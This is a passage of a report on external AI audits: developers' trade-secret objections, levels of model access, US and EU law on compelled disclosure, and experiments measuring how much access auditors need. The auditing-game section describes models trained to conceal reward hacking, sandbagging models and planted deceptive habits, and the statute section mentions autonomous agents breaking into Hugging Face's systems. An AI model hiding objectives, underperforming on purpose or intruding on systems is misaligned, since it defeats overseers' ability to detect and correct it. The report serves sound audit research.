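# Privacy-preserving infrastructure for external AI audits and developers' trade-secret objections

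## What developers want to keep secret and what auditors ask to see

An AI audit is an examination of an AI model, or of the company that built it, by someone outside that company, called either an auditor or an evaluator. An auditor might check whether a model can help an amateur break into a computer network, whether it lies to its users, or whether the company followed its own safety rules before a release. Auditors include government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research. Companies mostly take part by choice, but *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites recent laws in New York City, California and the EU as signs of a move towards compulsory audits.

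Auditors usually want to see more than developers want to show, and the reason developers give most often is confidentiality. Engineers have responded with privacy-preserving infrastructure, tools that let an auditor test a model without taking anything away. A research API is an interface that allows chosen operations on a model. With remote execution, the auditor sends code to where the developer keeps the model and gets back only approved results. A secure enclave relies on special hardware, a walled-off part of a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. A zero-knowledge proof uses cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Whether any of these tools meets developers' objections depends on what they are afraid of losing, since "trade secrets" covers many different things.

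Most of a model's value is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusted until the model gave useful answers. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them has the model, and the developer can't take back a copied file. Developers also want to protect the architecture (the layout of the network, such as the number and width of its layers) and the inference code, the software that runs the weights quickly and cheaply enough to serve customers. A rival couldn't rebuild the product from these alone, but could avoid many failed experiments.

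Developers also want to keep their training data and methods secret. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list what the fullest disclosure would include: the make-up of the dataset by category and language, the rules for filtering and removing duplicates, the use of human contractors, and how the company generates synthetic data. They accept that competitors could replicate such methods. Developers also hold logs of what users typed, and a leak of these would hurt the users first. Other material is sensitive mainly because it is dangerous, such as the thresholds of safety filters or collections of prompts that get past them.

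Auditors also have secrets to protect, mainly their test questions, though arguments about trade secrets tend to overlook this. A developer that has the questions can train its next model on them, deliberately or because they ended up in logged text, and scores then partly measure memory. An auditor who works through the developer's own interface reveals each question by asking it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies often decline to guarantee that they will not train on evaluation data. It calls for test environments in which the company can neither watch nor influence the tests, so that findings stay meaningful over time and across companies. In a double-blind evaluation, the auditor cannot see the model and the developer cannot see the questions.

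### What counts as a trade secret

US federal law defines trade secrets broadly. Under the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), almost any business, technical or scientific information can qualify, in any form, if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. It must also have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction for federal judges in the western United States, makes actual secrecy a separate condition. It also covers information that an employee has merely memorised, as distinct from the employee's personal skills.

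Weights and training recipes easily fit the definition of a trade secret. An unflattering safety result is a harder case. Hiding it may well help the company, but a trade secret's value has to come from keeping it from someone who could profit from knowing it, and it is debatable whether a bad test score qualifies. An auditor's unpublished questions might also qualify, since a developer would gain from having them.

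Showing a trade secret to an auditor does not by itself end its legal protection. The usual authority is the US Supreme Court's decision in *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974), which WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, reproduces. Harshaw Chemical had spent more than a million dollars learning to grow a 17-inch crystal for detecting radiation, which no one else had done. Several employees who had signed confidentiality agreements left for a new competitor, Bicron, which grew a 17-inch crystal within a year of starting. The Court held that federal patent law did not displace Ohio's trade-secret law. In the opinion, Chief Justice Burger wrote that an owner who reveals a secret "in confidence, and under an implied obligation not to use or disclose it" still has a secret.

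The federal statute works the same way. A person who learns a secret under a duty to keep it misappropriates it by disclosing or using it without consent. So does a rival who uses it knowing that it came through someone who owed that duty. An auditor under a non-disclosure agreement owes such a duty. The condition about reasonable measures also gives a developer a legitimate reason to insist on these agreements, because letting visitors read everything without any terms could count against it in court.

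Under US law, then, an audit does not destroy a trade secret just by letting someone in, as the simplest version of the objection claims. But in *Kewanee* the secrets still got out. Former employees who had signed agreements with Harshaw took its methods to a competitor, and the remedy was an injunction after the event, covering 20 of the 40 secrets Harshaw claimed. Such a remedy is some help to a company with a crystal process, but it would be much less help to a company whose weights were on a stranger's server.

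Trade-secret law also gives no protection against independent invention or reverse engineering, as Burger noted, and the federal statute likewise leaves reverse engineering out of its list of improper means. Someone who works out a feature of a model purely from its public answers may not have violated the statute, so in practice the developer's protection depends on what its interface doesn't reveal.

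### Levels of access

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. This is enough to learn whether a model can carry out a dangerous task when prompted skilfully. Black-box access varies, however. To evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received API access to the final model and a "railfree" version, along with the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A version without the usual safeguards helps an auditor distinguish inability from refusal. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published post.

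Black-box testing is limited partly by sample size. An auditor who draws 1,000 answers and finds none harmful can conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the true rate of harmful answers is below about 0.3 per cent. A service that gives a million answers a day could still give up to about 3,000 harmful ones.

Output probabilities help with this. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it assigns a score to every token it might produce next. These scores, the logits, convert into probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

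P(answer) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

An auditor who can read these numbers can estimate how likely a rare answer is without waiting for it to appear. The result is still an estimate because the product of the numbers covers one exact wording, and a harmful answer has many wordings. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could also analyse the numbers to recover the model's size and details of its architecture.

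The next kind of access covers activations and gradients. Activations are the intermediate values inside the network as it processes an input. Gradients measure how much the output would shift if each internal number changed slightly. With activations, an auditor can train a small detector, or probe, to recognize internal patterns associated with lying, which may reveal that a model's answer doesn't match its internal state. With gradients, the auditor can search systematically for inputs or internal changes that break the safeguards, while a black-box tester has to guess. Short of the model file itself, this access gives a dishonest auditor the most help in reverse-engineering the model.

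Fine-tuning lets an auditor train the model further on data the auditor chooses. It can show whether a dangerous ability remains despite the model's trained refusals, and how much work it takes to bring it out. That is a realistic worry for any model that customers can fine-tune themselves. Fine-tuning can expose the auditor's confidential information as well as the developer's, since the auditor's training examples may end up on the developer's machines, and a record of which examples worked would be useful to anyone planning misuse.

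With the weights, an auditor can do all of the above without going through the developer's interface. The auditor can also learn whether the model under test is the one the company deploys, which an auditor with less access largely has to take on trust. But an auditor can compute on the weights without possessing them, and most of the technical proposals rely on this. Charnock and colleagues observe that even white-box tests can run through an API while the parameters stay on the developer's servers. Brundage and colleagues list access to weights only in a "privacy-preserving" form.

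Testing a model can't show whether the company followed its own release rules, but decision logs and incident reports might, so auditors also ask for documents, code and access to staff. OpenAI's November 2026 terms for outside assessors, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cover source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and conversations with researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. Conversations matter because an outsider does not know which documents to ask for. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says of employees, "They tell you what you're missing." Encryption is not much help with these conversations, since the auditor has to understand what the employee says.

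Authors disagree on what to call the levels of access between black-box and white-box. Charnock and colleagues count the raw chain of thought as black-box and fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box. Brundage and colleagues count the chain of thought as grey-box and put fine-tuning in a separate "outside-the-box" class, along with documents and source code. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a proposal for investigating AI incidents, defines grey-box access as logs, prompts and records of tool use, with no view of the model's internals. A promise of "grey-box access" therefore means very little unless it lists the operations it covers.

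### Five claims inside the confidentiality objection

A developer that cites confidentiality to refuse access may be making any of several claims, and answering one may not answer the others.

1. Weights could be stolen. An auditor with deep access might copy the model or reconstruct part of it, and a thief might find the auditor an easier target than the developer. Charnock and colleagues think leaks by evaluators unlikely, but they rank white-box access as the riskiest kind. A weaker form of the claim reaches all the way down to black-box access: Goyal and colleagues point to research in which people used ordinary API access to infer features of a model or to train a copycat on its answers.

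2. Auditors learn methods and carry them to rivals. No file has to move for this to happen, and no bad faith is necessary either. A handful of specialist organisations test the models of competing companies, and an evaluator who has seen one laboratory's solution to a problem cannot unsee it at the next. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had this worry about evaluators working inside their offices, and that the remedies under discussion included barring an evaluator at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

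3. Published findings reveal secrets. Suppose an auditor concludes that a training method rewarded a model for deceiving its overseers. The evidence for that conclusion is a description of the training method. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what laboratories treat as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what matters for judging a model's risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions. No lock on the model helps here, because the leak is in the report.

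4. Users' or partners' data is exposed. Logs contain private conversations, and training sets may contain personal records or material under licence from other companies. The developer cannot simply waive this secrecy, because it belongs partly to other people. Brundage and colleagues note that privacy law limits access to some datasets.

5. The law forbids compelled access or requires compensation for it. This one concerns the power of the state, and would stand even if the auditor were perfectly discreet. Better tools bear on it indirectly at most, by reducing how much a government has to compel a company to reveal.

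Companies do not usually separate these claims. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the terms for Apollo Research's work at OpenAI let the company withhold information because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". "Security risks" could mean claim 1 or claim 4, and "IP protection" could mean any of the first three. Neither technical infeasibility nor staff time is a confidentiality claim, though Charnock and colleagues treat staff time as a serious obstacle in its own right.

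### Five tests for a demonstration

A working prototype is evidence against one of these claims only under certain conditions. It matters whether real secrets were at stake, whether anyone attacked the system, whether the access was enough for the audit, at what scale the system ran, and whether it would work with an unwilling developer.

Researchers often build their prototypes around models whose weights anyone can download. This is a sensible way to test whether the software runs, but a leak would have harmed nobody, so participants had little reason to be careful and no lawyer had to sign off. Trials also need people who try to cause a leak, because otherwise they show only that the system works when nobody attacks it. The second and third claims are especially hard to test this way, since logs don't record what people remember when they leave.

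Giving auditors enough access conflicts with protecting secrets, because the easiest system to secure is one that reveals almost nothing. An enclave that returns only an accuracy score may protect the weights very well and still be useless to an auditor looking for hidden deception. How much access an auditor needs depends on the task. Goyal and colleagues found that access to internals was decisive for catching a developer that manipulates its answers, but mattered less than data and computing power for measuring a classifier's bias.

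Scale includes the size of the model and the length and complexity of the audit. Brundage and colleagues write that a trial of secure enclaves by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had so far involved only small, non-production systems. Charnock and colleagues expect that enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs will have to become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them widely.

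The last question probably matters most for mandatory access, and a voluntary pilot is a poor way to answer it. A willing developer loads the right model, fixes the interface when it breaks and approves results promptly, whereas an unwilling one could supply a tamer model or delay approving results until after the release date. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits, based partly on how much bad faith by the company each could withstand. At the lowest level, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value, and at the second they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. Only the fourth is meant to work against a well-resourced company determined to cheat, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that level infeasible.

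## What the law says about compelled access to trade secrets

A developer that wants to refuse an audit outright can argue that the state has no right to compel one, or must pay if it does. In the United States, this argument usually starts from the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that trade secrets count as property under the clause. According to the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), *Monsanto* is the only case in which the Supreme Court has considered an alleged taking of trade secrets.

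A developer that wins a claim under the Takings Clause receives compensation. In *Monsanto*, the Court overturned an injunction against the disclosure law because the company could sue for compensation afterwards. The clause therefore doesn't prohibit compelled access, though having to pay a lot of compensation might deter a legislature from requiring it.

### Monsanto and the promise of secrecy

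Pesticide makers must register each product with the federal government before selling it across state lines, and the application includes the formula and data on health, safety and the environment. Monsanto objected to the Environmental Protection Agency disclosing what it had submitted. Congress had changed the rules twice, so whether its objection succeeded depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data.

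From 1947 to 1972 the statute did not address disclosure. The Court held that Monsanto could not reasonably have expected secrecy for data it submitted in those years, because nobody had promised it and the industry had long been a focus of public concern and regulation. In 1972 Congress let companies mark material as trade secrets and barred the agency from disclosing what they marked, so disclosing data submitted under that promise could be a taking. In 1978 Congress allowed publication of all health, safety and environmental data, including trade secrets. Monsanto had no claim for anything it submitted after that, because it knew the terms and accepted them in exchange for the right to sell in the United States, when it could have kept its data secret and sold its pesticides only abroad.

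If a legislature promises that auditors will keep everything confidential, developers have less reason to fear an AI audit and a stronger claim to compensation if the government breaks that promise. If the legislature instead announces in advance that findings will be public, developers have a much weaker claim, at least for material they submit after the law takes effect.

When Congress opened pesticide safety data to the public in 1978, it still exempted manufacturing and quality-control processes from disclosure. An AI statute could make the same distinction, publishing safety results while keeping training methods secret. That distinction would be hard to make when the training method itself caused the safety problem.

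### Drug prices, raisins and cigarettes

*Stolfi* shows how a modern court applies *Monsanto*. A 2018 Oregon law requires drug manufacturers to report costs, profits and the reasons for large price increases to a state agency. The agency posts the reports online but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. By May 2020, manufacturers had asserted 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports, and the agency had never published any of the material they claimed was secret. The trade association PhRMA sued anyway, arguing that any use of the public-interest exception without compensation would be a taking. A district judge agreed, but the Ninth Circuit reversed the ruling in August 2025.

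The judges used a test from *Penn Central* (1978), which weighs the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations, the economic impact and the character of the government's action. They rejected PhRMA's argument that every disclosure is an automatic taking, partly because the economic damage would vary by secret. On expectations, they found Oregon's law "materially indistinguishable" from the pesticide rules after 1978, and a manufacturer that disliked the terms could choose not to sell in Oregon.

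PhRMA replied that this choice was illusory, and it had some support in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). In that case, the government had required raisin growers to hand over 47 per cent of their crop as a condition of selling the rest, and the Supreme Court refused to treat this as a voluntary exchange. The Ninth Circuit distinguished *Horne* because the government had physically taken the raisins, and because access to a highly regulated market, such as the one for drugs, has not historically been a constitutional right.

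An AI developer would dispute that second ground. The court traced drug regulation to 1906, and general-purpose AI has no comparable history of regulation. A developer could fairly argue that it built its business when nobody regulated language models, so its position is closer to the raisin growers'. Each new disclosure law weakens that argument, because a company that trains a model after the law passes knows what it is agreeing to.

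The ruling is also narrow. PhRMA had challenged the law on its face, so it had to show that essentially every disclosure would be a taking, and the court said only that it could not conclude this. Expectations would vary with the secret and be weakest for health and safety information. Judge Bea agreed about the takings claim, but because Oregon's trade-secret law had long had a public-interest exception. In its petition to the Supreme Court, PhRMA (2026) says the decision means that a manufacturer "can never assert takings claims". The opinion doesn't go that far, though a later plaintiff would have trouble overcoming the comparison with the post-1978 rules. Scherer (2026) reported in *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions* that the Supreme Court asked the federal government for its view of the case in June 2026.

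In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), tobacco companies persuaded the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of New England, to strike down a Massachusetts law that made them list the ingredients of each brand and let the state publish the lists if this might reduce health risks. The judges disagreed about the reasoning, but a majority found a taking. A cigarette recipe is closer to the exempted manufacturing processes in the pesticide law than to toxicology data, and publication would have destroyed its value as a secret. A developer facing forced publication of its training recipe would cite *Reilly* first, but the case would be less useful to a developer that wanted to hide a test score.

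### xAI's challenge to California

California's AB 2013 has become an early test of these rules for AI. It requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training data. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a guide by an advocacy group that supports the law, lists the summary's required contents: the datasets' sources or owners, purpose, volume, and copyright status, any personal information they contain, how the developer processed the data, and its use of synthetic data. The law does not require developers to disclose weights or source code.

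xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 29 December 2025, days before the law took effect. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes its motion, which calls the statute a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that hands competitors a roadmap for training models like xAI's. The company also argued that the law compels speech in breach of the First Amendment and is too vague to follow.

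In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data disclosure law while xAI's challenge to it went on. He thought xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but an injunction requires a likelihood of winning. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. xAI had to show that the specific information it would have to publish was a trade secret, and PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that its claim was too abstract.

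xAI's rivals made its position harder. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their disclosures, and Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* argues that this leaves xAI to explain why its situation is different. That is a fair point about how little the law asks for. It is weaker evidence that disclosure is harmless, since a company can comply with a vague summary that tells competitors nothing and tells the public nothing much either.

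xAI's better argument may be about timing. AB 2013 also covers models that companies released before the legislature passed it, and the Institute for Law & AI suggests that this could strengthen a takings claim, because the developers had no notice of the terms when they did the work. The *Monsanto* Court looked at the law in force when the company submitted its data. The institute looks at the law when the company developed the information. For a model trained in 2023 and documented in 2026 the two approaches give different answers.

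The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case and cited their court's earlier rulings upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. No decision had been reported by early December. If the Supreme Court takes up the Oregon case, it could change the law the panel seemed ready to rely on.

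The drug-pricing ruling is also the nearest guide on speech. The court classed the required reports as commercial speech, which the state may regulate if the regulation directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. It found that correcting the imbalance of information between drug sellers and buyers was a substantial interest, though satisfying curiosity would not have been. Judge Bea dissented on the requirement to explain price increases because he thought those explanations were not commercial speech. A law that makes a developer justify its safety decisions in public would be more open to that objection than one that makes it list datasets. A disclosure law is probably easier to defend if someone other than the developer publishes the information, since the majority approved of Oregon publishing it and leaving the companies free to say what they wanted.

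### Showing a secret to an auditor

All of these disputes were about publication, which an audit does not require. In *Monsanto* the Court treated the power to exclude others as central to a trade secret, and an auditor bound to silence leaves that power mostly intact. If a developer's weights stay on its own servers while a sworn examiner runs tests on them, it is hard to see what the government has taken. None of these cases decided whether such an audit is a taking, and a developer whose secrets leaked through a compulsory auditor would have a much stronger claim than one that objected before any leak.

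On-site audits raise a separate problem. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a California rule letting union organisers onto farms was an automatic taking because it gave outsiders a right to enter private land. An auditor with a statutory right to work in a developer's office is in a somewhat similar position. But the Court allowed for reasonable health and safety inspections required as a condition of a licence, permit or registration. A legislature that wants on-site audits would therefore probably do better to make them a condition of registration than to create a free-standing right of entry.

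The law does not settle whether compulsory access is wise. xAI's worry about giving competitors a roadmap could be entirely correct even if its constitutional claim fails. A government with every legal right to inspect a model could still lose the weights through an auditor's badly secured laptop. In takings cases, courts consider what owners could reasonably expect and how much disclosure would cost them, and say little about how to keep a secret safe once the state can demand it. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details are legitimately confidential, but argue that outsiders can keep secrets. They suggest showing the most delicate material on site to only part of the audit team, and using AI to summarise what is too sensitive to share directly. They also point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, penetration testers and potential acquirers.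 The comparison is useful, but a company chooses its penetration testers and acquirers, and might not get to choose its auditor under a mandatory regime.

### Europe puts access and secrecy in one statute

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives regulators an express power of access. Under Article 92, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may evaluate a model if the documents requested from the developer are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and may request access through an API "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must state the legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of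 up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

"Further appropriate technical means" is broad enough to include a secure enclave, remote execution or direct work on the weights, but the Commission doesn't have to prefer any of them. The Act leaves the detailed arrangements to implementing acts. Before requesting access, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the developer about its internal testing and safeguards, where the two sides could agree on a method.

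Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect confidential information, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must have adequate cybersecurity measures, and must delete the data once they no longer need it. The duty has exceptions taken from the EU's trade-secrets directive, which protects some disclosures by whistleblowers and journalists. These provisions contradict the claim that European law forbids compelled access, but they don't establish whether a regulator's computers could withstand a serious attempt to steal a frontier model.

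The EU AI Act's most specific wording about technical means of access is in an annex on high-risk systems, which include some biometric tools. When an outside certification body has to assess such a system, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, where appropriate through an API or other remote-access tools, with security safeguards. If every other reasonable means proves insufficient, the body can make a reasoned request for the trained model itself, including its relevant parameters. EU law therefore provides for giving an outsider access to a model's weights as a last resort, for a class of systems quite different from a general chatbot.

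The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) adds some detail for the most capable general-purpose models. The Code is voluntary, and developers sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a proper search finds no suitable evaluator. For monitoring after release, the Code lists ways to give outside evaluators access, including through an API, on the developer's premises or on hardware the developer supplies. Signatories also agree not to train on evaluators' inputs or the resulting outputs without permission, which protects the auditor's secrets as well as the developer's.

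### State laws that rely on redaction

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that includes the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Developers may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law doesn't require them to admit an auditor, so it doesn't need rules on enclaves or remote access.

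The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) also requires developers to report only some accidents to the state. Goyal and colleagues explain that mandatory reporting covers narrowly defined "critical safety incidents", which centre on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. When autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the breach did not trigger a mandatory report.

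New York's legislature distinguished more sharply between the public and the regulator. Under the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, a developer could remove trade secrets from the safety protocol it published, but state officials could see a copy redacted only where federal law required it. The governor signed the bill that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law. Having separate copies for the public and the state lets a company protect its secrets from competitors while still disclosing them to the state. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for audits, with redacted reports for the public and full ones for boards and, in some cases, regulators.

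Two California bills introduced in 2025 concerned who would check AI developers. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify developers, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. A register could help with the worry that an auditor will carry one laboratory's methods to the next, because the state could identify and remove that auditor, but it would not stop files from being copied. Federal bills would go further and require audits of frontier companies, as Goyal and colleagues note, and the conditions on access would matter much more under those bills.

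### Source code in trade agreements

Developers can also point to several trade treaties that restrict governments from demanding source code. Under Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, no party may require access to source code owned by a person of another party, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using the software. Because the clause protects foreign owners, it would not help an American developer against an American state, but it might help one against a Canadian regulator.

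The same article makes an exception for regulators and courts, which may require a company to make code available for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or judicial proceeding, subject to safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. A footnote adds that this disclosure should not harm the code's status as a trade secret. The treaty doesn't specify the safeguards.

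An inquiry into one model after an accident fits the exception easily, but a standing rule that every model must pass an audit before release looks more like a condition of sale. A private auditor may not count as a "regulatory body" unless it works on a regulator's behalf. It is also unclear whether the clause covers weights. Weights are numbers produced by training, whereas source code is text that programmers write and an "algorithm" in the treaty means a defined sequence of steps. A regulator could plausibly ask to test the weights without asking for code.

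Other agreements are looser. The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade pact, limits its source-code clause to mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure.

### How courts let opponents inspect secrets

US courts have long made companies disclose trade secrets to people the companies distrust. Each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant evidence from the other, and if that evidence is confidential, the judge can issue a protective order limiting who may see it and how they may use it.

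The federal court in Northern California offers a model order for highly sensitive cases that shows how detailed these limits can be. One side puts its source code on a secured computer in a secured room, with no internet connection. The other side's reviewers can read the code there and ask for printouts of limited portions, but they can't copy it to their own machines. Before an outside expert sees anything, the company that owns the code learns the expert's name and past clients and can object. Because people remember what they read, someone who has seen an opponent's technical secrets may also have to stay out of patent work in that field for two years after the case ends. A judge can punish anyone who breaks the order.

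AI companies have had to work under similar terms. In *The New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI set up two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) so that the newspaper's lawyers and experts could search its training data for the newspaper's articles. In November 2024 the lawyers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased their search results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the original folder structure and file names, so the lawyers could no longer use it to show where the articles had been used. They said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a settings change that the plaintiffs had requested.

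The episode shows the risk of letting the party under inspection run the machines. Keeping the data on OpenAI's side protected OpenAI, but it also meant that one engineering mistake could undo days of an opponent's work. The newspaper could complain to a judge, whereas an auditor working under a private agreement would have to negotiate beforehand for its own copy of the results or for a log that the developer could not alter.

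Litigation is also an easier setting than an audit in some ways. The question is fairly narrow (did the company copy these articles?), and the inspection ends when the case does. A safety auditor may have to look for a problem nobody has described yet, then return for the next model. Still, courts have made opposing parties show each other their source code and training data often enough that a developer can't very well argue that compelled inspection is legally unthinkable, though it can dispute the terms.

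## Experiments on how much access an audit needs

Even a law that compels access may not settle how much access an auditor needs. In January 2024, outside auditors of proprietary models could usually do little more than send prompts and read replies. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this was not enough. A black-box auditor can test only a limited sample of inputs, has to guess which ones are worth trying, and will probably miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. The auditor also can't test a safety filter separately from the model behind it.

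They illustrate what internals add with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect examples and look for a pattern. With the activations, the auditor can train a classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's internal state. If the classifier can't do it, the model is probably not adjusting its answers to the user's politics, even on prompts the auditor never tried. (A badly built classifier would fail too, so this is better evidence but not proof.)

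Casper and colleagues based their case on a survey of existing research, and acknowledged that some black-box attacks on language models were competitive with white-box ones. They did not insist that developers hand over the weights. In their comparison of techniques, an auditor with "de facto white-box" access, which means working through a sufficiently flexible interface, can do everything an auditor with the model file can do except copy it.

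In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur called black-box access the necessary minimum. They noted that it carries less risk than deeper access and tests the system as it would behave in practice. Both papers could be right, because some audits may need access to a system's internals and others may not. To find out which, researchers have to run the same audit with different levels of access.

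### Searching for planted flaws

In an auditing game, researchers train a flaw into a model and ask people who don't know what the flaw is to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one with four teams. They trained a language model to pursue reward hacking, or gaming the scores it receives in training, and then to conceal this objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues add that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to API access did not.

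This is fairly direct evidence that deeper access helps, but only one team was limited to an API. That team lacked access to both the model's internals and its training data, so the result provides little evidence about audits where a developer offers activations through an interface but keeps its data secret. Jordan Taylor and colleagues ran a similar game that year on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests, and black-box access was again not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

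People can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each have one of 14 bad habits, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each habit with either example conversations or invented documents describing it, and used two methods to train the model not to confess, which made 56 models in total. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, searched each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each search and succeeded if any of them was right.

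With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of searches. The best results, between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent, came from three tools that did not require access to the model's internals. One makes the model begin its answer with words the auditor chose, another makes it write the user's next message instead of its own, and the third makes it continue raw text outside the chat format. In each case a second AI model supplied many varied prompts, and without those prompts the tools were no better than chat.

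Tools that read or altered activations had mixed results. On the models easiest to audit, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models trained more strongly against confession, they lowered it by almost 4 percentage points. The worst tool steered the model towards honesty by adding a pattern to its activations, and the overall success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. The steered models often confessed to misbehaviour they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

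The experiment weakens the assumption that an auditor who sees more will necessarily find more, but it does not show that auditors can do without access to a model's internals. The agent often had good evidence and failed to use it. When one tool pointed to patterns about competitive programming in a model that cheated on coding tests, the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A better auditor might have done more with the same information. Flaws that researchers plant by fine-tuning may also be easier to find than flaws that develop gradually during training.

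The best tools in this experiment would also require a developer to give up less, because the auditor never gets access to the weights. But they go beyond what a chat interface offers, so a developer would have to provide them specially, and they can reveal how it trained the model. When the agent made one model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, because its training conversations had contained such users. This was how the agent discovered that the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. A developer that wants to keep its training data secret could object to that tool as reasonably as to a request for activations.

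Smaller studies also suggest that the value of access to a model's internals depends on the flaw. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted biases in models for clinical use and had an AI auditor look for them. Three white-box tools each helped the auditor find racial biases, but steering lowered its recovery score for age biases by 0.21. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers studied models that conceal a secret, such as the user's gender. While a model refused to reveal the gender, its activations still carried a strong signal of it. The auditor knew roughly what kind of secret to look for, which a real auditor often wouldn't.

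A fair test must also ensure that a black-box auditor has only black-box access. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), GPT-6 Astra audited medical prediction models by sending them inputs through a calculator tool. The researchers removed file paths and other clues from the error messages, recorded every call the auditor made, and counted its attempts to look inside the tool. They also gave it the weights of two models, but neither had a planted flaw, so this could show whether weights lead to false alarms but not whether they help an auditor find a real problem.

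### Trading access against data and computing power

An auditor with little access might make up for it by asking more questions or building a larger detector. Goyal and colleagues set out to measure how far this works, using a method with seven steps:

1. Choose an audit task, such as measuring how differently a classifier treats two groups.
2. Choose a way to score the auditor, such as the average error of its estimates.
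3. Design a probe, here a small neural network that turns whatever the auditor can see into a verdict, and plan to train it on cases with known answers.
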